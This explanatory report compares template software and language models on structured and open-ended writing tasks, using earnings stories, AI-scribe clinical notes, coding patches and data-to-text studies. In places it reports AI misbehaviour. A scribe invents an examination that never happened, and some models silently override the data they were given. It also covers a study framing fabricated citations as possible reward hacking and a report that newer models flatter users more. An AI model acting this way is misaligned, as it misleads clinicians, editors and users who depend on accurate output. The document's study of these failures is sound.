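# How reliable AI is on structured and open-ended tasks, and how people decide what to trust

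## Structured tasks, open-ended tasks and silent errors

Newsrooms, clinics and software companies now have computers do much of the writing that people used to do, including financial reports, medical notes and program code. Some of the software follows rules written by hand, and some uses a language model, a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. A common view is that rule-based software makes few errors on repetitive work with clean data, while language models, on more open-ended work, produce text that looks finished but contains mistakes nobody notices. How well the evidence supports this view depends on what is being compared, and three pieces of work help clarify this.

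### An earnings story, a clinical note and a bug fix

On 27 January 2015, minutes after Apple released its quarterly figures, the Associated Press (AP) published a short story about them, headlined "Apple tops Street 1Q forecasts". Apple had earned $3.06 a share, and analysts had expected $2.60. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's guide to automated journalism, software from a company called Automated Insights wrote the story from figures in a database that Zacks Investment Research maintains. AP had worked out the structure of such stories with Automated Insights in advance, and its editors planned to check every story at first and move to spot checks later. This kind of software is a template system, which applies hand-written rules to data fields and doesn't use a language model when it generates the text.

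The clinical note comes from a telephone consultation in which the doctor said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. An AI scribe, a product that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, then produced a note for signature with a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report the case in *One note in three*. They found it when they ran recorded and scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. No real patient took part.

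For the code change, suppose a user of an open-source program reports a bug. A coding agent, which is a language model that can run commands and edit files, reads the report, searches the program's code and submits a patch. The patch passes the project's automated tests, but one of the maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the project, still has to read it. Four maintainers reviewed patches at this stage for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real bug reports, and a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. When maintainers rejected a patch, they gave as the main reason that it did not fix the problem, that it broke something else, or that the code did not meet the project's standards.

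### What makes a task structured

The earnings story differs from the other two in its inputs, in how fully anyone can describe a correct result beforehand, and in how much work it takes to check. These properties often occur together, so people tend to treat them as one.

The tasks differ first in their inputs. The software that wrote the Apple story received every fact in a labelled field. A scribe works from a conversation, in which names may be inaudible and the doctor may propose one treatment and then change their mind. A bug report is somewhere in between. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, a critique of coding benchmarks, says many of their flaws arise because people wrote the original reports and patches for each other, often over long exchanges, so the problem description, the code the project accepted and the tests do not always match.

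Complete inputs are harder to get than they seem, even in finance. In July 2015 an automated story wrongly reported that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the start of the year, when they had more than doubled in value. The Columbia Journalism Review recounts that Netflix had split each share into seven and the software didn't adjust for the split. A share that doubles and then splits seven ways trades at about two-sevenths of its old price, which looks like a fall of 71%.

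The second property is whether someone can specify the correct output in advance. Before the quarter ends, an editor can write down what the earnings story should be for any set of figures, including the rule that profit above the analysts' average "surpassed" expectations. Nobody can do this for a consultation. Two good doctors would write different but acceptable notes, and each would have to judge which of the patient's remarks mattered. Many different patches can also fix the same bug. OpenAI points out that the tests attached to a patch can be too strict because their writers meant them to confirm one particular change, not to set a standard that any correct solution would meet.

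Some AI output also takes more effort to check than others. A program can compare the figures in an earnings story with the data feed. Tests can check code in a similar way, but only for behaviour somebody thought to test. To check a clinical note, a person has to recall the conversation or go back to a recording. The effort also depends on who is checking. *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes reporters who check AI summaries of articles they have just written. They already know what a right answer looks like, while anyone else would have to find out first. By the same reasoning, the doctor who was on the call is much better placed to check the note than a colleague who opens it a month later.

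A structured task is one whose inputs are fixed fields and whose correct output someone can fully specify in advance. An open-ended task is one where someone must judge what matters and many outputs are acceptable. Structured tasks usually come with a quick way to check the output, but this is not part of the definition, because some open-ended tasks have one too. Fixing a bug, for example, is open-ended, but a quick check can settle part of whether the fix is right. Taking a food order fits neither definition neatly. Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, trained small language models to turn requests such as "i want a pie with pepperoni and extra cheese" into records that an ordering system can process. Each request has only one right record, so the output is easy to specify, but the input is whatever the customer says, and the kitchen has no easy way to tell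 that a record is wrong.

### Task and system

The kind of task is separate from the kind of system used for it. Template systems have also done open-ended work. StatsMonkey, one of the first commercial prototypes, wrote recaps of baseball games. It is easy to write a rule that the team with the most runs wins. A sports journalist can also tell from experience which moments turned a particular game, but the Columbia Journalism Review's guide describes how hard it is to convert that judgment into a rule for every game.

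Large language models (LLMs) also do structured tasks, such as data-to-text, which means turning structured data into prose. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine models small sets of facts and asked them to express each set in one or a few sentences. Each fact was a triple of subject, relation and object, such as a battle, the relation "date" and a year. They scored the sentences for faithfulness, marking down both missing facts and unsupported claims.

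| | Structured task | Open-ended task |
|---|---|---|
| Template system | An earnings story from a data feed | A recap of a baseball game, with rules for picking the decisive moments |
| Language model | Sentences from subject–relation–object triples | A clinical note from a consultation; a patch for a reported bug |

Many popular comparisons run along the diagonal of this table, from AP's earnings stories to a chatbot or a scribe. These comparisons change the task and the system at once, so if the scribe makes more mistakes, we can't tell whether the language model or the job is the cause. If it's the model, deployers should prefer templates wherever they can get them. If it's the job, a template system would do no better with a rambling conversation, and a language model working from clean fields might do nearly as well as AP's software. Evidence from the top-right and bottom-left cells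 can separate these explanations, but everyday discussion includes too little of it.

A fixed format adds to the confusion because it can make an open-ended task look structured. Clinical notes often have standard headings, and software can make a language model follow a set form. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a feature for developers, ensures that a response contains every required field and uses only permitted values where a field has a fixed list. Ahmed and colleagues observe that such constraints can prevent unreadable output, but a readable food order can still be wrong. For example, they report that a model trained only on genuine orders turns "hehe hehe" into an order for a pizza.

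The telephone note is a clinical example of this. It had a heading for the physical examination, but no examination had taken place, so the scribe should have left the section blank or noted that none was done. Instead, it wrote up the patient's history as if the doctor had observed it. Deciding what belongs under a heading, and whether anything does, takes the same judgement as writing the note without headings.

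### Silent errors

A silent error is one that neither the output nor the existing checks reveal. Ahmed and colleagues use pizza orders to show how silent errors differ from detectable ones. If the model refuses a request or produces something the ordering system cannot read, the system can ask the customer again. But the system accepts a readable record even when it lists the wrong pizza.

Whether an error is silent depends on what the operator checks. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) uses "silent semantic failure" for a bug on which a coding agent submits a plausible patch in all five attempts and every patch fails the project's tests. Nothing crashes and no attempt comes back empty, so an operator who only checks whether the agent finished sees no sign of a problem, though running the tests would reveal it at once. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had already passed the tests,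 so a team relying on tests alone would have missed any fault they found.

A commission error is a statement in the output that the source contradicts or does not support, such as a record of an examination that never happened. An omission is something important in the source that the output leaves out. In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues used, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered. The note includes a prescription but leaves out the patient's answer.

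Commission errors and omissions call for different kinds of checking. A reader with the transcript can determine whether a dose is right or whether anyone mentioned a symptom. To find an omission, the reader has to decide what should have been in the note, and competent people will disagree about that. Some commission errors are also hard to check. In another consultation, the doctor proposed a thumb spica (a splint that keeps the thumb still), immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a wrist brace. The note said "Thumb spica applied". Fox and colleagues could not fit this into the categories they had drawn from earlier audits, since the scribe had neither invented the splint nor misheard a denial. By the definition here it is a commission error, because the conversation contradicts it, but a checker who only searched the transcript for "spica" would find the word and miss the error.

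### Trust and reliance

Whether a silent error does harm depends partly on the person who receives the output. Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches its actual reliability on the task. The idea comes from research on machinery. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They define calibration in terms of trust, which can exceed what the system can do (overtrust) or fall short of it (distrust). Trust and reliance usually rise and fall together, though an operator may trust a controller and still have no time to switch it on. Reliance is more practical to measure because an outsider can see it.

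Quakebot, a template system at the *Los Angeles Times*, is an example of people trusting a system too much. It drafts a story whenever the US Geological Survey issues an earthquake alert, and a staff member reviews the draft and publishes it with one click. In May 2015, sensors in California picked up signals from earthquakes in Japan and Alaska, and the Survey mistakenly reported three sizeable earthquakes in California. Quakebot drafted three stories, and the editor published them without confirming that the earthquakes had happened. The task was highly structured, but comparing the drafts with the alerts would not have revealed the error because the alerts themselves were wrong. Checking Twitter would have helped, since the Survey's own count of tweets about an earthquake was zero per minute.

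Lee and See's example of too little trust is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

Lee and See also describe functional specificity, which means that a person trusts each part of a system according to its abilities instead of trusting the system as a whole. A doctor with this kind of trust might skim the follow-up plan in a scribe's note but read the examination section closely after every telephone call.

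Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence that it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines it similarly, emphasizing that people discount contradictory evidence. The European Union's definition is broader. Under the AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which includes reliance when nothing suggests a mistake.

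From here on, "omission" and "commission" errors refer only to errors in the AI's output. The older formal definition, by Mosier and colleagues, uses the same terms for human mistakes. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes it in a discussion of hiring software. Under that definition, a person commits an omission error by missing a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error by following bad advice.

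### Kinds of evidence

Controlled tests can keep the task the same while changing the system, or the reverse, but they use tidier material than people meet at work. Published corrections come from real use but include only errors that somebody noticed, so there may be many silent errors even when few corrections are published. Auditors can find silent errors by comparing outputs with their sources, though the number they report depends on how strict they are. Expert reviewers of code or research can judge whether a piece of work is good enough to use, which can't be established just by passing a test. Experiments on readers and operators measure whether people catch errors and when they defer to a system, but the tasks usually matter less to participants than their own jobs do.

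An error count means little without a human baseline, the result that human work gets under the same review. METR's maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, without being told which patches were human-written. Researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that checks or grades another system's output, for part of the review, but the judge can also make mistakes. Kochelka and colleagues compared five judge set-ups with their own ratings before choosing one.

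## Why templates and language models fail in different ways

A template system and a language model can both write "profit rose 20%", but they produce the sentence differently. This affects which mistakes are likely and how easily someone can trace and correct them.

### How a template system writes a story

Suppose the quarterly results of an invented company, Brightwater Tools, arrive in a data feed.

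| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Company | Brightwater Tools |
| Quarter | third |
| Profit | $12 million |
| Profit a year earlier | $10 million |
| Earnings per share | $0.60 |
| Analysts' average estimate | $0.55 |

The software reads the fields and calculates the change in profit: the $2 million difference divided by last year's $10 million, or 20%. Then it tests a condition. If profit rose, it chooses the sentence "[Company] said profit rose [change] to [profit] in the [quarter] quarter". It has other sentences for profit that fell or stayed the same. A second test compares earnings per share with the analysts' estimate. Finally, the software inserts the values:

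> Brightwater Tools said profit rose 20% to $12 million in the third quarter. Earnings of $0.60 a share beat the analysts' average estimate of $0.55.

More elaborate systems also choose what to write about. The Columbia Journalism Review guide describes baseball software that uses statistics to find unusual events, ranks them by importance and arranges them into a story. People also write the rules for these choices. One *Los Angeles Times* project issued a crime alert when a neighbourhood had at least three crimes in a week and significantly more than its weekly average for the previous quarter.

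Software like Brightwater's always writes the same story from the same fields, so an error can only come from bad input, a wrong rule or a case nobody foresaw.

If the feed gives Brightwater's profit as $120 million, the story will give the increase as 1,100%, even though every rule worked as intended. The false Californian earthquakes also came from bad data. If the programmer writes a wrong rule, such as dividing the change by this year's profit instead of last year's, Brightwater's increase will be reported as 17%, and every other story that reports a change in profit will have a wrong percentage too.

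Now suppose the rule is correct but Brightwater lost $10 million last year. The difference between that loss and this year's $12 million profit is $22 million, and dividing it by minus $10 million gives "profit rose −220%". The formula works for companies that made money in both years, and the person who wrote it did not consider the others. AP's software made a similar error when Netflix split its shares.

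Designers can prepare for some inputs that a system's rules don't cover. Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, had a language model write thousands of short Python rules for turning subject–relation–object triples into sentences. The finished system runs without the language model. If no rule fits the whole input, the system splits it into parts. If that fails too, it prints the subject, relation and object in order, which is clumsy but keeps to the data.

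A wrong rule can put the same error in thousands of stories. Once someone notices the wrong percentage in one story, a programmer can correct the formula and the publisher can regenerate every story that used it. Some of Warczyński and colleagues' rules also produced statements that the data did not support. An experienced programmer took an average of three minutes to fix each of five such cases, picked at random. Five is a small sample, and the programmer already knew which outputs were wrong. In a newsroom, someone has to notice the error first, and "rose 17%" looks as plausible as "rose 20%". An error that affects only one company may go unnoticed even longer.

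### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with no separate rule for rising profits. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. When it writes, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Given Brightwater's figures, a good model will assign "20%" a very high probability after "profit rose", but other continuations will still have a small chance.

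A language model's errors can therefore differ from one run to the next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the birthday is in autumn. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls this confabulation, meaning that the model answers without enough knowledge and its answers are arbitrary or contradict each other. Removing the randomness would make the answer to one prompt repeatable, but a different company name or order of fields can still change the probabilities, so a correct story about Brightwater doesn't guarantee a correct one about the next company.

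Some errors do recur. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three in all ten trials. One likely reason is that models process words in chunks, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", instead of letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spells the word and reliably finds one D. So a better model can remove a class of errors. But there is no single line of code for a deployer to correct, as there was for Brightwater's percentage. The deployer can change the instructions or the model, but then has to test again.

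### From one statement to a whole document

Even a low error rate per statement can add up over a document. If each statement has a probability *p* of being wrong, and errors occur independently, the chance that a document of *n* statements contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a document makes 30 statements and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 0.99^30, or about 74%. About 26% of such documents would contain at least one error.

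Independence means that an error in one statement doesn't change the chance of an error in another. Without this assumption, the same 1% rate still gives an average of 0.3 errors per document, but the share of documents with an error can be anywhere from 1% to 30%. The share is 1% if one document in a hundred is wrong throughout and the rest have no errors, and 30% if no document has more than one error.

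In practice, failures often cluster. Fox and colleagues verified 618 failures in 565 clinical notes, but only 31.3% of the notes contained any. If failures had occurred independently and at the same rate in every note, about two thirds of the notes would have contained at least one.

Statements also differ in difficulty. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a small number of key tokens, which hold a long text together, and proposes separate error rates for these and the rest. If the same is true of statements, a long document is not necessarily much riskier than a short one. Suppose five of the 30 statements have a 5% chance of error and the other 25 have a 0.2% chance, so the average is still 1%. The share of documents with an error hardly changes, at just over 26%. If the document doubles to 60 statements and all the new ones are easy, the share rises to 31%,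 while the simple formula gives 45%.

Long tasks can also fail more often than the formula implies. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models completed repetitive tasks without a mistake. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for short sequences, then fell to zero faster than it would if errors were independent, because earlier steps affected the error rate of later ones.

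The formula fits template systems poorly because their errors cluster across documents. If the percentage rule is wrong, every story that reports a change in profit is wrong until someone fixes the rule.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues explain in two steps why language models make confident false statements, often called hallucinations. The first step concerns pretraining. Imagine a test with equal numbers of valid and wrong responses, in which the task is to sort them. Any language model can serve as the sorter if we label a response valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They prove that

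error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model's own output is wrong, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and wrong responses. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model's output and the training text fall above the threshold. This gap is one kind of miscalibration, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. If wrong responses far outnumber valid ones and a model can't tell them apart, it will also produce wrong ones.

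A language model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a person's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those facts appear many times in the training text.

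This result applies to models straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), however, describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that a model can still avoid giving a false answer by declining to respond, but that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

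The second step explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by declining. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so declining is better. More generally, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points.

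Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. On SWE-bench, one of the nine, a coding agent that reports it could not find the bug scores the same as one that submits a bad patch.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether different scoring methods would favour a simple safeguard. They gave four leading models 4,326 factual questions, with and without the safeguard, which made the model answer twice and decline if the answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced both errors and right answers, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved scores at every penalty for wrong answers that they tried. With penalties of three and nine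 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. The experiment shows that accuracy scores can discourage a useful safeguard, but not that such scores caused the models to guess.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compares open models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Across 900 questions, the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations sharply increased this rate in the post-trained models but not in the pretrained ones. This fits the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported. However, Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be greatest where inventing a citation was most tempting, and it wasn't. The models may instead have been following an instruction to supply citations.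 Settling the cause would require changing the reward during training.

Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that a Stanford study repeated 50 published tests of model weaknesses on twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models hardly ever invented references, but they flattered users more.

It is less clear how far the theory applies to earnings stories and clinical notes, where the facts are in the input, so the model doesn't have to recall them. A scribe that fills in an examination section when there was no examination might do so because it tends to always answer, or because it fails to distinguish what the patient said from what the doctor observed.

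Penalizing wrong answers does not fully solve the problem either. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) examines how training can collapse when a model is allowed to decline to answer. If the model declines on every attempt at a question, all the attempts earn the same reward, so training has no better attempt to reinforce.

### Tasks with automatic checks

When a program can check whether an answer is right, developers can train a model on the results. The model attempts a problem many times, the program checks each attempt, and the developers adjust the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. A program can check millions of attempts at low cost. Right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess over "I don't know", but the model gets better at the task because a plausible wrong answer earns nothing.

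No program can decide whether a clinical note contains everything that mattered in a consultation, so developers must use ratings from people or other models. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Naboulsi built a simple grader that scored only surface features of citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. It rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, largely because they contained more citations. Checking would have separated real support from invented support, but it takes a lot of work.

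Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked results and how well it does on open-ended work. Their main question is whether AI can automate AI research. Most evaluations of this use tasks with easily checked results, and models have improved rapidly on them. In their own first trial of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. This is evidence of a gap, but one round of reviews can't show that the gap is growing. Progress is also easier to see when scoring is automated, so part of the apparent gap could come from measurement. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trial with newer models, which would better test whether the gap is growing.

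Some open-ended tasks are easy to verify. A theorem can have many acceptable proofs, and finding one requires judging which approach is promising. Yet language models now prove very hard theorems, and a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. So open-endedness does not by itself lead to error. But the program checks only that the proof supports the formal statement. A mathematician still has to decide whether that statement expresses the intended theorem. Software tests leave a larger gap between what is checked and what is intended.

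Kalai and colleagues' formula doesn't imply that open-ended tasks must produce more errors either. As valid responses become more numerous relative to wrong ones, the term |V|/|E| grows and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls. Longer answers do offer more places to go wrong. Kalai and colleagues count a biography as an error whether it contains one false statement or ten, though they acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural. Models can also fail on tasks with one correct answer that anyone can specify in advance, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

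None of this theory gives the actual error rates of systems in use. The pretraining result sets a minimum error rate for models that few people use without further training. The compounding formula requires a value for *p*, and the result depends heavily on it. If documents contain 30 independent statements each, 3% of them will have an error when the error rate per statement is 0.1%, and 79% will when it is 5%. Similarly, the theory of templates lists the possible sources of error but not how often a data feed is wrong or how many unusual cases a programmer has missed.

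## Controlled tests of writing from data and of summarising documents

Theory does not establish the actual error rates, so researchers measure them. They choose the inputs, run several systems on them, and have people or an LLM compare each output with its source. They have tested both writing from data and summarising documents this way, and a few studies test the same language models on both.

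### How a data-to-text test works

A test item is usually a small set of triples, the subject–relation–object facts described earlier. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, give this example (NLG is natural language generation):

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Chopin | birthplace | Poland |
| Chopin | birth year | 1810 |

The system has to express every triple and add nothing. "Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland" is faithful. "The composer Chopin was born in Warsaw in 1810" is unfaithful because the data include neither a profession nor a city, even though Chopin really was a composer. "Chopin was born in 1810" is true but omits the country. A grader can check each triple without deciding what is important, so the task is closer to structured than open-ended, although several wordings are acceptable.

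In 2020 Craig Thomson and Ehud Reiter published a study in which people counted the errors in computer-generated basketball reports. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (2024), Zdeněk Kasner and Ondřej Dušek collected new data that models were unlikely to have seen in training. They found errors of meaning in most outputs of the open models of the time. Newer models do much better.

### True, false and invented facts

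In 2026, Kochelka and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from under 2 billion to over 120 billion parameters. The inputs come from questions that native speakers wrote about local Czech and Slovak matters, which models are less likely to have memorised. There are 1,023 sets of true facts, each with one to nine triples. For most of these, the researchers also made a counterfactual version, by swapping in other names, places or dates of the same type, and a fictional version with invented names. Each model had to express all 2,847 sets in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers in Germany, for a total of 11,388 outputs per model.

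Kimi K3, the language model they chose as their main judge, scored each output from 1 to 5 for faithfulness. These are the averages:

| Models | English | Czech or Slovak, same as the data | Czech or Slovak, the other one | Upper Sorbian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.97 | 4.97 | 4.92 | 4.85 |
| Medium | 4.94 | 4.91 | 4.87 | 4.29 |
| Small | 4.70 | 4.45 | 4.44 | 1.43 |

A fair number of outputs can be flawed even when the average score is close to 5. Scores are whole numbers, so the large models' average of 4.97 in English means that, by this judge's count, between 0.75% of their outputs (if every flawed one scored 1) and 3% (if every flawed one scored 4) had a flaw. For the small models, the range is 7.5% to 30%.

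Kimi K3 also sorted the errors into types. For the large models, each type appeared in under 1% of outputs, except for wrong relations between the right entities, which reached 1.3% on inputs that the models had taken for fiction. Small models wrote in the wrong language or copied the raw triples in 21% to 35% of outputs. Their collapse in Upper Sorbian is therefore mostly a failure to write the language, and is weaker evidence of how they handle data. Scores generally fell as the number of triples increased, though those of gpt-oss-120b, one of the two large models, stayed level.

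The counterfactual inputs test whether a model overrides data that conflict with what it learned in training. One dated the Battle of White Mountain, fought in 1620, to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, despite an instruction to preserve every value exactly. It also rejected 1848 as the release year of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because Kryl had not yet been born. Such corrections might help an editor if the model flagged them, but a model that makes them silently will also change figures that are surprising but correct.

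These cases were rare. On average, counterfactual inputs scored only 0.049 points below true ones. An extra instruction to treat the triples as authoritative didn't help, and Llama 4 Scout's average fell from 4.77 to 4.59. Limited knowledge of Czech and Slovak affairs may partly explain why the gap between true and counterfactual inputs was so small, since even the large models were right only a little over half the time when the researchers asked them to classify the inputs as true, counterfactual or fictional. It can't be the whole explanation, because the large models scored 4.92 on inputs they had classified as counterfactual and 4.94 on those they had classified as true.

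The choice of judge affects the results more than any of these factors. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored the same outputs and put the counterfactual penalty at 0.177, three to four times Kimi K3's estimate. It reported unsupported statements in 3% to 11% of the large models' outputs, depending on how the models had classified the input, while Kimi K3 reported them in under 1%. However, Kimi K3 usually found more omissions.

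Kochelka and colleagues trust Kimi K3 because it agreed better with their own ratings. On 108 outputs not used to tune the judge's instructions, it gave the same score as the human rater 71% of the time, compared with 48% for DeepSeek. But Kimi K3 was also lenient. Compared with the human ratings, it scored outputs from true inputs 0.35 points too high and outputs from counterfactual inputs 0.16 points too high. That 0.19-point difference is about four times the measured penalty, so there may be no real penalty. The human-rated sample deliberately included many poor outputs, so the 0.35 figure doesn't apply to the large models' averages. Still, "under 1%" probably makes the models look slightly better than they are.

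### Language models that write template systems

A language model can also write the rules of a template system, as one did for Warczyński and colleagues. Their study and Lango and Dušek's compare such systems with a model that writes the sentences directly. Both studies use WebNLG, a standard set of triples with human-written reference texts. They include BART, an older and much smaller language model, which the researchers trained further on WebNLG.

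Warczyński and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write the rules one at a time, each from a set of triples and its reference text. Lango and Dušek used several language-model agents and no reference texts. One agent designs the program and another writes its functions. A third writes test cases, a fourth runs the program on them, and a fifth works out why any tests failed and sends the code or the whole design back for revision. The process stops when every test passes or the attempts run out. Lango and Dušek chose a program written by GPT-4.1 for human grading.

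Experts then read a sample of outputs from each system, 75 in Warczyński and colleagues' study and 100 in Lango and Dušek's. A major hallucination is a fact that the data don't support, and a minor one is a slip such as a misspelt name. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches the reference texts, from 0 to 100. The researchers computed it on a much larger set of outputs.

| Study and system | BLEU | Major hallucinations | Minor hallucinations | Omissions |
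|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warczyński and colleagues: rules by Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 13% | 4% | 8% |
| Warczyński and colleagues: Llama 3 70B, prompted directly | 38.3 | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| Warczyński and colleagues: BART | 53.3 | 33% | 20% | 19% |
| Lango and Dušek: program by GPT-4.1 | 39.3 | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Lango and Dušek: Llama 3.3 70B, prompted directly | 36.2 | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| Lango and Dušek: BART | 43.5 | 40% | 22% | 25% |

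BART has the best BLEU score in both studies but also by far the most invented facts, so BLEU is a poor guide to accuracy. The template systems beat direct prompting on both BLEU and BLEURT, a score from a trained model that is meant to capture meaning as well as wording. Their BLEURT scores are 0.157 against 0.113 for direct prompting in the earlier study, and 0.184 against 0.106 in the later one.

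The two studies differ on accuracy. On 75 outputs, Warczyński and colleagues found about ten major hallucinations with the rules and about five with direct prompting, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suspect that errors had accumulated, since some rules came from example texts that the language model had made up and others contained bugs. Lango and Dušek's experts found no hallucinations in the output of the GPT-4.1 program. That is a strong result for a small sample, although a system that hallucinated in 3% of its outputs would still produce 100 without a hallucination about 5% of the time. The program's omissions were no rarer than those with direct prompting.

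A bigger problem with treating the later study as evidence for templates is that GPT-4.1 wrote the program, while Llama 3.3 wrote the sentences it was compared with. Lango and Dušek also tested a program written by Llama 3.3, which gives a fairer comparison. An LLM judge found unsupported facts in 4.9% of that program's outputs and 4.4% of the sentences Llama 3.3 wrote directly, and omissions in 12.6% of the program's outputs and 8.0% of the direct sentences. Having the same model write rules instead of sentences therefore did not make the output more accurate. Having GPT-4.1, a better rule-writer, write the rules did improve accuracy, at least on unsupported facts.

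Templates had a clear advantage only on counterfactual triples. The judge flagged unsupported facts in 21% of Llama 3.3's direct outputs on these triples, compared with 3% on true triples from the same source. For the GPT-4.1 program, the figure rose from 3% to 7%. The program has no stored knowledge that could override the data, so its rise must come from the judge or from rules that handle swapped names badly. Llama 3.3's rise is much larger, and some of it is probably real, although the judge was Llama 3.3 itself. The newer models that Kochelka and colleagues tested show little sign of this weakness.

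The programs were also brittle, as hand-written templates are. Some crashed when a test set used a different date format from the one they were built for. But they were easy to repair. Two software engineers could find the line of code responsible for a given word in about ten seconds, and they fixed every omission the experts had found, nearly always within five minutes.

### Summaries of documents

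None of the benchmarks for summarising documents includes a template system, so from here on the comparison is between language models, and sometimes between models and people.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The sources included very long documents, science papers, European laws in 24 languages and groups of articles to be summarised together. Three crowd workers rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it. They ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. On a five-point scale, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher for coherence.

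The difference in ratings means that strong models of early 2026 had visible room for improvement on documents, though it doesn't measure how often they made errors. Large models have almost no room left to improve on triples. Liu and colleagues also found that the result can depend on what counts as an error. On the science papers, human summaries scored below the models' average when graders accepted only facts from the source, because the human writers had added background. Their scores recovered when graders checked claims against outside knowledge.

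Error rates for summaries vary widely between tests. In August 2025 Vectara (2025), a company that keeps a public leaderboard, reported a hallucination rate of 0.7% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, reported 6.7% for the same model on one collection of news articles and 29% on another. In all three tests, the model had to write a short summary of a passage.

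The inputs and the graders explain much of the spread. Vectara used short texts for its leaderboard, with a median of about 217 words, and graded the results with its own detection model. The 29% comes from FaithBench, which uses articles whose summaries had caused the most disagreement among automatic detectors. The 6.7% comes from RAGTruth, a collection of output from six older models in which people marked the unsupported words. Tamber and colleagues left out every source on which none of the earlier models had made a mistake, which raises the rates, but their LLM judge, o3-mini-high, tends to miss hallucinations, which lowers them.

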